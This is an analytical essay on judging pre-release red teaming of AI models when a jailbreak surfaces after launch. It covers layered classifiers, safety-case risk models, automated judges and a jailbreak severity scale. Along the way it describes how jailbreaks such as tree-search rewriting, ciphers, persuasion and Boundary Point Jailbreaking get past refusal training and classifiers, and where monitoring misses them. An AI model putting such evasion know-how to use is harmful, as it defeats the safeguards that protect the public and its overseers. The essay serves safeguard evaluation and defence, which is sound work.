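# What a jailbreak found after release shows about the red teaming done before it

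## What red teaming before release is for, and when it is adequate

Pre-deployment red teaming means attacking an AI model before its release, on the developer's behalf or with its permission, to find the ways it fails. People or programs try to get the model to do things its developer has forbidden, such as writing malicious software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this before releasing their most capable models, and publish part of the results in a system card, a document released with the model describing its tests and protections.

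Once the model is released, anyone with access can try to get past its protections, and some people succeed, occasionally within days. A break is a way past the protections found after release by someone outside the developer's testing. When people hear of one, they tend to ask whether the developer tested the model properly. The answer depends on what the testing was supposed to achieve, and people who argue about it often have different aims in mind.

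### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and a current model has several kinds. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block any they classify as dangerous. It searches accounts' past use for patterns of abuse and bans the people responsible. It also restricts the riskiest version of a model to customers it has vetted.

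Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has all of these. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. In Fable 5, a detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks like a cyberattack to a second, separately trained language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most products, a blocked request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Using two stages saves money because the expensive second stage doesn't have to check all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Anthropic system in which only about 10% of traffic reached that stage. The first stage can also be more sensitive, since a false alarm there leads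 to a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

Anthropic also makes the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. Because of this margin, a jailbreak (a way of prompting or using a model that gets past its safeguards) can succeed without unlocking anything an attacker would want.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into three kinds in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop someone who has access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep such a person from getting access at all. Maintenance safeguards, which include finding and patching new jailbreaks, keep the other two kinds working over time. Coverage of jailbreaks tends to leave out maintenance safeguards.

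A test may cover only one layer of safeguards. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from attacks on the main model with the production safeguards switched off, so they are evidence about refusal training but not about the classifiers. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, complain in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that evaluations usually concentrate on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

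### Who does the attacking

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists the industry's options: internal safety teams, external red teams, access programmes for researchers, bug bounties that pay outsiders for the flaws they report, and exercises that set attackers against defenders. Government institutes and automated attackers now belong on the list too. Fable 5's cyber safeguards went through most of these kinds of testing before launch, and the results Anthropic reported vary a lot by tester.

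Anthropic's automated attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained to help with anything. It had up to 400 turns per run and could rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 57% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. A contractor, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a single ransomware task and made no progress. Another, Trajectory Labs, completed one of the harder tasks after spending five days adapting an earlier attack to the launch version of the safeguards. A public bug bounty drew around 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at about 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked for one task. The AI Security Institute's red team needed a few hours to get answers to single offensive cyber questions, and about two more days to get the model through some steps of longer attacks.

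Results ranged from complete failure to success within an afternoon, so the total number of hours means little without knowing who worked them. The targets also differed. The public bounty and most of the contractors' work tested Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself, as Anthropic disclosed.

### What a test produces

The most obvious product of red teaming is a list of flaws that the developer can fix. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company keeps old jailbreaks and runs them again on each new model, so that one it has already dealt with does not return unnoticed.

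Red teaming also measures how much effort a break takes, which is more useful for judging later breaks. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers and get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. Against the older version, the attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, about one per 53,000. Against a redesigned version, they found 2 in 226,000, about one per 113,000. Four attacks on the older version got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the redesigned version did the same, and it took 100 hours to find. Both versions had vulnerabilities, but the figures show that the redesigned one was harder to break. The exact ratios are unreliable, because the redesigned version's query rate is based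 on two vulnerabilities and its time on one attack.

Finally, red teaming provides evidence for the decision to release. OpenAI compiled an internal Safeguards Report on GPT-6 Astra, which informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and its leadership's judgement that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. If the results don't reach anyone with the power to delay a release, red teaming can still lead to bug fixes, but it doesn't inform that decision.

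### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a crossword website runs a chatbot that may give hints but must never give answers. One user finds an odd phrasing that makes it reveal 14 across in Tuesday's puzzle but doesn't work for 15 across or for Wednesday's puzzle. This is a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a single behaviour or task. Another user writes a paragraph that gets the answer every time when pasted in front of any clue in any puzzle. This is a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks in a domain. If the second user posts the paragraph online, other people can use it without any skill.

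Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that the AI Security Institute's experts found in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

Definitions of "universal jailbreak" vary. For Cunningham and colleagues, it is a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The definition in the 2025 example safety case described below is much stricter. There, it is a mechanical recipe that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as if it had no safeguards. The claim that a model has no universal jailbreak is therefore stronger under the first definition, because it rules out more jailbreaks.

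### Four standards of adequacy

The most demanding standard for red teaming is that it finds every flaw. If one attempt in a million exposes a flaw, and attempts are independent, a red team that makes 100,000 attempts will miss it about nine times in ten, while a public that makes ten million will almost certainly find it. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from each other, but that mostly helps the public. The AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Both models fail the standard, so it cannot be used to distinguish them, even though one was far better defended.

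Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to one intermediate version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, and no single jailbreak got fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and substantial effort. It would be odd to call the bounty testing careless because better-equipped testers later succeeded.

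A gentler standard is that the testing matched the care that peers take. A developer would meet it by hiring two contractors, running a bounty for a month and giving a government institute a week with the model, if its two closest rivals did the same. But a week may be too short for all three of them. And since, as the GovAI researchers point out, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, this standard can only compare what went into the testing. The standard also fails at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level of cyber capability, so OpenAI had no earlier launch of its own at that level to copy when it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test the protections.

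Red teaming can also be judged by whether it supported the developer's public claims. This is often the easiest criterion to check from outside, provided the claim is clear. Anthropic wrote before launch that it did not expect Fable 5's classifiers to be perfectly robust but did expect them to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It left readers to infer whether any jailbreak would count as a failure or only a universal one. If any jailbreak counts, the AI Security Institute's success within a few hours, reported in the same document, had already contradicted the claim. The claim still stood on launch day if only a universal jailbreak counts, which is probably the intended reading because the next sentence is about universal jailbreaks.

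The last standard is whether the testing led to a sound decision about release. That decision depends as much on how dangerous the model is as on how strong its safeguards are. If a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, its developer can rightly release it after very little testing of its weapons safeguards. If a red team reports an easy universal jailbreak in a highly capable model, and the developer releases the model unchanged because the launch date is fixed, the developer has made a bad decision despite good testing.

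A developer can meet some of these last three standards and fail others. Suppose a small firm releases a modest model after 40 hours of testing, and writes in its system card that the testing lasted 40 hours, was in English only, and shows nothing about what determined experts could do. The firm has done less than the big developers do, but its public claims are fine and its decision to release probably is too. If a large developer spends 3,000 hours on testing and then announces that nobody can jailbreak its model, it has done more than its peers, but the first jailbreak will show that it made a claim its testing could never have supported. It may well have been right to release the model anyway.

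For judging a jailbreak found after release, testing was adequate if it was good enough to support the release decision and the public claims that relied on it. This combines the last two standards. Testing does not have to find everything to be adequate. Peer practice is still useful evidence of adequacy, since a developer that did far less testing than its rivals should explain why.

### The safety case: how long a break takes, and how fast the fix comes

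If no developer can promise that a model will resist every jailbreak, developers have to promise something else. The most careful version so far is a safety case, an idea borrowed from industries such as defence. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts that definition for AI misuse. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of the harm, but once the model becomes capable of it, the argument has to rest on safeguards.

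The AI Security Institute recommends five steps for arguing that safeguards are sufficient. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, whom they must stop, and under what assumptions. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use and gathers evidence that they work, with third parties collecting or checking that evidence. It plans to reassess the safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and plans are enough, and ideally shows its reasoning to outsiders.

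*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer. It focuses on novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each tester has gotten answered after a given number of hours. Banning testers would ruin the experiment, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add for each ban.

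The hours then go into a model of risk. Suppose a novice using an unprotected assistant gets through Q harmful requests a day. Then r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the total time spent evading them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the same answers give the same chance of success, only later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of causing the harm after a given time with the unprotected assistant, and p_post is the same chance with safeguards on. If 60 requests at 6 a day would take ten days, and evasion adds fifty, the novice needs sixty days to get equally far. Many will give up first. To estimate how many, the developer asks experts how long people of this kind persist, and writes f(t) for the share who invest time t. With a attempts a year and damage D for each success, the yearly risk is

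R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the harm the release adds, and it has to stay below a threshold set in advance.

In this model, the developer uses red teaming to estimate E(r), and a later jailbreak matters to the extent that it shows the estimate was wrong or E(r) has changed. A narrow jailbreak that takes a week to build and unlocks one request barely changes E(r). A universal jailbreak posted on a public forum reduces it to nearly zero for everyone who reads the post.

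Clymer and colleagues plan for jailbreaks found after release. Their developer keeps testing after release, buys jailbreaks on black markets if necessary, and commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or restricting access. In their simulation, which used example numbers, a universal jailbreak defeated the safeguards completely and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so correcting the deployment within a month was quick enough. They acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary and that the risk model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The plan also relies on attempts to cause harm taking weeks, and they offer no solution for harm that needs only a handful of answers or a few days.

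The developer claims that a jailbreak will take at least a certain amount of effort, and that the developer will catch it and fix it in time. A jailbreak can contradict some parts of this claim but not others.

| Part of the claim | A break that contradicts it | A break that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Getting through takes at least the stated effort | People no more skilled than the red team manage it with far less work in total | It took more work than the stated minimum |
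| The test requests represent what attackers want | It unlocks a dangerous task unlike anything in the test set | It unlocks something harmless that the safeguards block out of caution |
| The safeguards tested were no stronger than those in use | It works on the released product but fails on the version tested | It works on both |
| Bans slow attackers down | The attacker works for weeks on one account | The attacker loses account after account |
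| The developer will catch and fix breaks in time | The method circulates past the promised deadline | The developer blocks it before the deadline |

The effort row is the easiest to misread. One person may get lucky and find a jailbreak in an afternoon after others have spent thousands of hours failing to find one, and those hours count towards the total.

The table does not list the mere existence of a jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak surfaces four months after release, but finding it took more work than the developer's stated minimum and the developer fixes it in two days, the safety case still holds. A narrow jailbreak can weaken the safety case more. If amateurs need only an hour in total to unlock one task from the developer's own test set, and the method still works six weeks later, the developer was wrong about both the effort required and the time needed for a fix.

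## Establishing what was broken and how serious it is

A break counts against a developer's claims only if it happened as described, and early reports often don't establish that. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of the model apparently giving useful answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) treated the claim as fact in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that the model's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". But an Anthropic spokesperson said in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general information from public sources, and that talking the model out of a refusal does not disable the classifiers.

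Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Pliny is known for jailbreaks and Anthropic sells the model. A few checks can settle most disputes of this kind. An outsider with the prompts can do nearly all of them, but only the developer can see whether its account monitoring detected the attacker.

### Why claims need checking

Failed attempts rarely become news. If the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty had been attacking independently, the public would probably have heard about their two narrow jailbreaks but not the other 100,000 or so attempts. Screenshots have the same problem on a smaller scale, because three alarming answers look the same whether the attacker asked three times or four hundred.

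Some of those who claim jailbreaks also sell security products. In *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 0DIN counts 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, and recommends its own scanner for measuring them. The numbers could still be right, and they indicate that Anthropic has made a lot of progress. But 0DIN benefits if readers worry about jailbreaks, and a count leaves out how much each one unlocks, even though one that produces working ransomware would matter more than eleven that produce rude poems.

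The third reason is that researchers often use AI models to judge whether an attack succeeded, and these models make many mistakes. A study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, described below, shows most clearly how large the problem is.

### Did the developer forbid it?

Developers allow many things that look alarming in a screenshot. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It prohibits ransomware, malware, sabotage of physical systems and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders. It also intends to block "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits or breaking into a system to test it, until it can better restrict this work to trusted people. It expects to allow much of the "low-risk dual use" category, which includes scanning public systems, though the safety margin still blocks a large fraction of it. The last category is benign work, such as debugging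 and installing patches, which the classifiers should not block.

Answers from the first two categories are failures of the safeguards, but answers from the last two are not, even if the attacker worked hard to get them. The cyber safeguards don't cover some popular targets. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

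Finding vulnerabilities is harder to classify. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, because defenders need to fix them, but wants to block it from finding flaws that only top experts could. So nobody can tell whether an answer broke the policy from its text alone, without knowing what other models can do. The dispute over a finding that reached the White House in June was partly about this kind of distinction. The security executive Katie Moussouris judged the behaviour to be "the model working as intended" for defence, in a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026).

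Anthropic published these categories only when it redeployed Fable 5 after a short withdrawal, and it warns that the classifiers' behaviour may change. A break should therefore be judged against the policy in force on the day it happened. A developer that hadn't published a clear policy by then can fairly be criticised for that, and writing one afterwards shouldn't excuse the omission.

### Is the answer correct, and would it help an attacker?

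A jailbreak can get a model to write ransomware that doesn't run. To check whether the output works, someone competent has to run the code on an isolated machine, or a specialist has to read the whole answer.

Many jailbreaks disguise a question in a cipher or an elaborate story, so the model has to deal with the disguise as well as the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax, and it used to give sceptics some reason to expect poor answers from a jailbroken model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers put multiple-choice science questions to each model, first plainly and then through each jailbreak. They tried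 ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. These losses were 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points of accuracy. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 mostly fell in between, with more capable models losing less, though there were exceptions in two of the five question sets. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning scored higher than an unmodified Sonnet 4.5 on every set.

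Much of the difference came from the ciphers, which the stronger models could decode and Haiku 4.5 often could not. Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, the drop was 21.8% on the set that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, performance fell by 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with anything.

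Multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for the ability to build a weapon, and the 40% figure suggests that jailbreaks may still reduce performance on long, practical tasks. But a developer can no longer dismiss a jailbreak of a strong model by assuming that the answers must be poor. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on such a loss of performance in safety cases.

### What automated judges count as a success

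Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually give the job to other models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a list of 7,826 harmful requests, using HackAgent, an open-source toolkit from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In three of the four kinds of attack, an uncensored AI model reworded each request. One kind explored several versions at once and developed the promising ones (tree search), another rewrote a prompt after each refusal, and the third made a single attempt at persuasion. The fourth kind applied fixed disguises to the requests.

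During the attacks, a fast automated scorer flagged apparent successes. Three models from different companies then re-evaluated each flagged answer, and Franco counted it as a success if at least two classified it as harmful. This gave 1,620 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5.

Franco acknowledged in a later version of the study that the panel had a serious flaw. One of the three judges had approved 99–100% of the answers it judged, so a single vote from either of the others was enough for a majority. Franco replaced the panel with five newer models and required four of them to agree. The totals fell to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 620 for Fable 5.

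Franco also reported the share of flagged answers that the five judges confirmed in each campaign. Dividing the confirmed counts by those shares gives the approximate number of answers the scorer flagged.

| Model and attack | Scorer flagged (approx.) | Three judges confirmed | Five judges confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, tree search | 1,230 | 901 | 667 |
| Opus 4.8, repeated rewriting | 2,150 | 347 | 333 |
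| Opus 4.8, persuasion | 430 | 287 | 235 |
| Fable 5, tree search | 660 | 477 | 393 |
| Fable 5, repeated rewriting | 600 | 162 | 177 |
| Fable 5, persuasion | 60 | 42 | 33 |

The scorer counted more than six times as many successes for repeated rewriting against Opus 4.8 as the five judges did. Fixed disguises, which are not in the table, almost never worked. About 47,000 attempts on each model produced 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5.

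The five judges disagreed so much that a success rate means little without the number of votes needed to count an answer as harmful. The share of flagged answers that each judge called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. For tree search and persuasion combined, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.37% if the vote must be unanimous. For Fable 5, the figures are 4.45% and 0.82%.

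Judges can also miss real successes. Franco's panel reviewed only what the scorer had flagged, so it couldn't recover anything the scorer had missed. Franco read a sample of confirmed answers from Fable 5.1, a newer model added in the later version, and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or educational framing. Most of these then supplied what the attacker had asked for. Anyone judging from the opening lines or a cropped screenshot would have marked them as safe. Nobody has yet checked the totals by hand on a large scale.

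The totals also combine very different harms. The requests include ransomware and child exploitation, but also insults, copyright infringement and legal advice. Only 6 of Fable 5's 620 confirmed answers concerned cybersecurity, compared with 289 of Opus 4.8's 1,315, so the total of 620 is a poor measure of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The study still matters, because tree search got harmful answers to 10.2% of the child-safety requests put to Fable 5.

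### Does it work again, and on which product?

A report of a break should state the model version, the product, the date and the number of attempts, because these details can show whether there was a break at all. Most products pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker could mistake an answer from that older model for a jailbreak of Fable 5 and post it. This may explain some of Pliny's screenshots, though SecurityWeek doesn't report where the disputed outputs came from.

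Versions with similar names can behave very differently. In Franco's tests, persuasion worked on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1. Part of the gap may come from the newer attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1. Still, a jailbreak of one version is poor evidence about the other until someone tries it there.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a few failures to reproduce a jailbreak don't prove that it doesn't work. If a method works one time in ten, and attempts are independent, five attempts will all fail with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The checker has to run the attempts before the developer patches the method, or get the developer to restore the old safeguards for a test.

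None of this is possible when the claimant keeps the method secret. On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld it. There are good reasons to do this, because posting a powerful jailbreak openly lets bad actors harvest dangerous information before developers patch it, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. But outsiders can't check from the announcement alone how many tasks the method unlocks, how often it works or which safeguards it defeats. Without those details, the announcement shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the developer's testing very much, since the existence of another jailbreak is hardly a surprise.

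By contrast, Anthropic had the method for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues described in 2026, so it could confirm and measure a serious weakness in its own product. Zhu and colleagues ran the attack against Anthropic's classifiers on three models, using 25 forbidden biology questions. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, depending on the model. The attack reduced the ability of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only 2%.

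A jailbreak can be independently confirmed without making the method public. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, covers universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI, which had good reason to hope the findings were wrong, reproduced the attacks and put mitigations in place. Pliny could get most of the same benefit by giving the method in confidence to a competent third party, which would try it on tasks it chose itself and publish the success rate.

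### Could the attacker have got it elsewhere?

Some forbidden answers are available from a search engine, or from a weaker model that will give them without a jailbreak. Testers can check this by giving the same task to other public models and to a person with ordinary tools, then having someone compare the results without knowing which is which. Anthropic used this kind of comparison in the June dispute with the government, saying in a statement quoted by Willison that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a bypass.

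The comparison has to cover the whole task. Suppose a jailbroken model explains the eight steps of an attack, and each step appears on some public web page. A novice might still need weeks to find the pages, put them in order and work out which one is out of date. "It's all on the internet" is a weak defence if the model does all this in an afternoon, but a strong one if it only paraphrases the first page of search results. Anthropic's reply to Pliny, that the real outputs contained only general public information, could be true in either case, and only someone who reads the outputs in full can tell which case applies.

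Developers who use this defence should name the tools they compared against. The defence could also be circular. If two developers both have weak safeguards, each could call its own jailbreaks harmless because attackers can get the same help from the other's model. Comparing with models that answer without a jailbreak avoids this.

### Does the method carry over to other tasks?

A checker can test whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal by applying it unchanged to tasks its inventor did not choose. The share of those tasks it unlocks directly measures its breadth. If the inventor has to rewrite the prompt for each new task, the result depends partly on the inventor's skill, and other people can't simply copy the jailbreak.

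Franco's 620 confirmed answers from Fable 5 came from an attacking model that worked on each request separately, and most of the requests failed. The large total therefore doesn't show that one prompt works as a universal jailbreak. The toolkit is still a reusable method, because anyone can run it on any request without expertise, and tree search will succeed about 5% of the time against Fable 5. That rate is low for someone who needs answers to twenty particular questions in sequence, but it may be good enough for someone who would be satisfied with any one of a hundred harmful outputs.

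Breadth matters most for harms that take many steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak gets past one obstacle and must find another jailbreak for the next, and each search takes time and risks a ban.

### Did the other layers fail too?

The last check is how far the attacker got through the safeguards as a whole. Pliny's June claim was mostly about coaxing the model to continue after it had refused. Anthropic reasonably argues that this leaves the classifiers running, so the screenshots could be evidence of a weakness in refusal training without showing anything about the classifiers.

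Franco's study has a related gap because it examined only the text returned by a hosted service and did not model the output filters and monitoring that a finished product may have. Fable 5 returned an empty answer to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts. Among the requests it did answer, tree search succeeded 9.74% of the time, close to the 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's overall advantage against tree search therefore came largely from the empty answers. From outside, it is hard to know whether the model itself or some other safeguard produced them.

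The 92–100% figure for Boundary Point Jailbreaking covers only the classifier. A real-world attacker would also have to avoid Anthropic's offline monitoring while preparing and using the attack.

The developer holds nearly all the evidence. It can see whether its systems flagged the account, how long that took and whether anyone else used the same method. In June, Anthropic said a review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Outsiders can't verify that. Reviewers also find only what they know to look for, and a jailbreak that evades the classifiers may evade the review too. The statement deserves some weight, but less than if an independent body had done the review.

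### Scoring severity: the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After establishing these facts, people still have to judge how serious the jailbreak is. Software security has long had shared scales for rating flaws, but there is no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic has published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners in its Glasswing security project. The scale has five bands: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.

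A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the model produces many candidate answers and only an expert could pick out the good ones, the score goes down.
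- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same method works on. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work it takes to get from the method to a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

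Capability gain comes first because a zero there ends the scoring and puts the jailbreak in band 0, even if it is public, effortless and works on everything. This is sensible, since attackers don't benefit from the spread of a method that gives them nothing new.

Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional band. Anthropic can then raise the band but not lower it. It might do so if the jailbreak has already produced a critical new flaw in widely used software, if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with others. An option like this is needed because the scores are added together. A secret method that is hard to use and works only once would score low on three of the four axes, even if the one thing it produced was catastrophic.

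Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In all three examples, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model and gets it to find the flaw in essentially the same way. Two examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, so the jailbreak gives attackers something new and rates as more severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak falls into band 0.

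A jailbreak's severity rating needs a date because it can change even when the safeguards don't. It can drop a band because public tools have caught up, or rise suddenly if someone posts a confidential method online. Someone using the scale to judge the earlier testing should use the capability gain and breadth as they stood when the break happened. Discoverability is harder to judge, because a leak doesn't show how difficult the method originally was to find.

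The obvious objection to the scale is that Anthropic wrote it and would use it to grade its own failures. The rule against lowering a band offers limited protection, because whoever sets the four initial scores has already made the important choices. Capability gain is especially easy to influence, because a developer can bring it to zero and end the scoring by choosing a generous list of existing tools for comparison. By Anthropic's account of the June finding, other models found the same flaws unaided. That would make the rating zero, but a government that disputed the comparison would also reject the rating.

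Anthropic argues that developers and governments need consistent terms for discussing jailbreaks, and it has invited criticism of this draft. An imperfect shared scale seems better than none. According to AI Frontiers, researchers who report weapons jailbreaks through developers' bounty programmes currently cannot see the rubric used to grade their findings. With a published rubric, a researcher who puts a jailbreak in band 3 and a developer who puts it in band 1 can at least find the axis on which they disagree, and often run a test to settle it. This works only if the developer also shows its evidence, including the comparison tools and the outputs, to someone independent of the developer.

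## Finding out what the red team had tested

A confirmed break counts against a test only if the test could have found it. Suppose a developer hires biologists to attack its chatbot in English, and an outsider later finds a flaw in the same model's coding agent. The biologists did nothing wrong. The developer may still be at fault for releasing the coding agent without including it in the test, but judging that decision takes different evidence, such as how much harm the agent could do.

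The scope of a test consists of the model, safeguards and harms the developer asked the red team to test, and the access, time and methods it allowed them. In ordinary computer security, a red team and the organisation that hires it settle much of this in advance. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares that field with AI red teaming, describes "rules of engagement" that cover the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and the legal limits. It finds that AI red teams haven't yet shown the same commitment to coordinating with the organisations they test. An outsider usually has to work out the scope from the system card.

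### What to look for in a system card

Eleven facts are worth looking for, and each can change what a later break means.

- Which model and which version of the safeguards the testers attacked. Developers often change safeguards right up to launch. GPT-5.6 also comes in three versions, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity but Luna, the cheapest, doesn't. A test of Sol is therefore weak evidence about a break of Luna.
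- Which harms the testers tried to get help with, and in which languages. A team looking for malware in English could easily miss a method that works only for chemistry or only in Korean.
- How many testers there were, and what they were good at. A chemist may not know how to jailbreak a model, and a skilled jailbreaker may not notice that the resulting recipe is wrong.
- How many hours they worked and how many attempts they made, for each harm separately. If a team spends 2,990 hours on hacking and ten on biology, the total of 3,000 hides the fact that it barely tested biology.
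- What access they had. This includes whether they used the chat app or a programming interface, and whether they could retry or rewind a conversation without losing their accounts.
- What they automated. A program can make more attempts overnight than a person makes in a year, so a combined count of attempts mostly measures the program.
- What they counted as a success. A team that counts only complete and correct answers will report fewer jailbreaks than one that counts any forbidden sentence.
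- What they found. A team that found nothing may have faced strong safeguards or may have been weak itself. It helps to know whether the same people have broken other models.
- Which flaws the developer fixed, and who checked the fixes. Rerunning an old attack shows that this exact attack no longer works, but someone also has to look for variants.
- What the developer changed after the testing. If it made a classifier less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it may have reopened a hole that the testers had helped to close.
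- Who controlled what the testers could publish. If the developer could veto bad news, the absence of bad news means less.

The testers' instructions matter as well, at least when the testers are AI models. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The vaguest version might name only "physical harm", while the most detailed named a particular poison. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting sets and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. The vaguest and the most detailed instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the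 harm.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that results published without the testers' instructions are "uninterpretable". I think that is too strong for successful attacks, because a jailbreak that works is a problem whatever the developer told the testers.

It is closer to the truth for failures, because a team that found nothing may have had instructions to test the wrong things.

### Why hours mean little without access

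A developer that announces "thousands of hours of red teaming" tells readers very little unless it also describes what access the testers had. For comparison, a lock with five dials of ten digits each has 100,000 combinations, and trying them all at ten seconds each takes nearly 280 hours. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, opening the lock takes at most 50 tries, or less than nine minutes.

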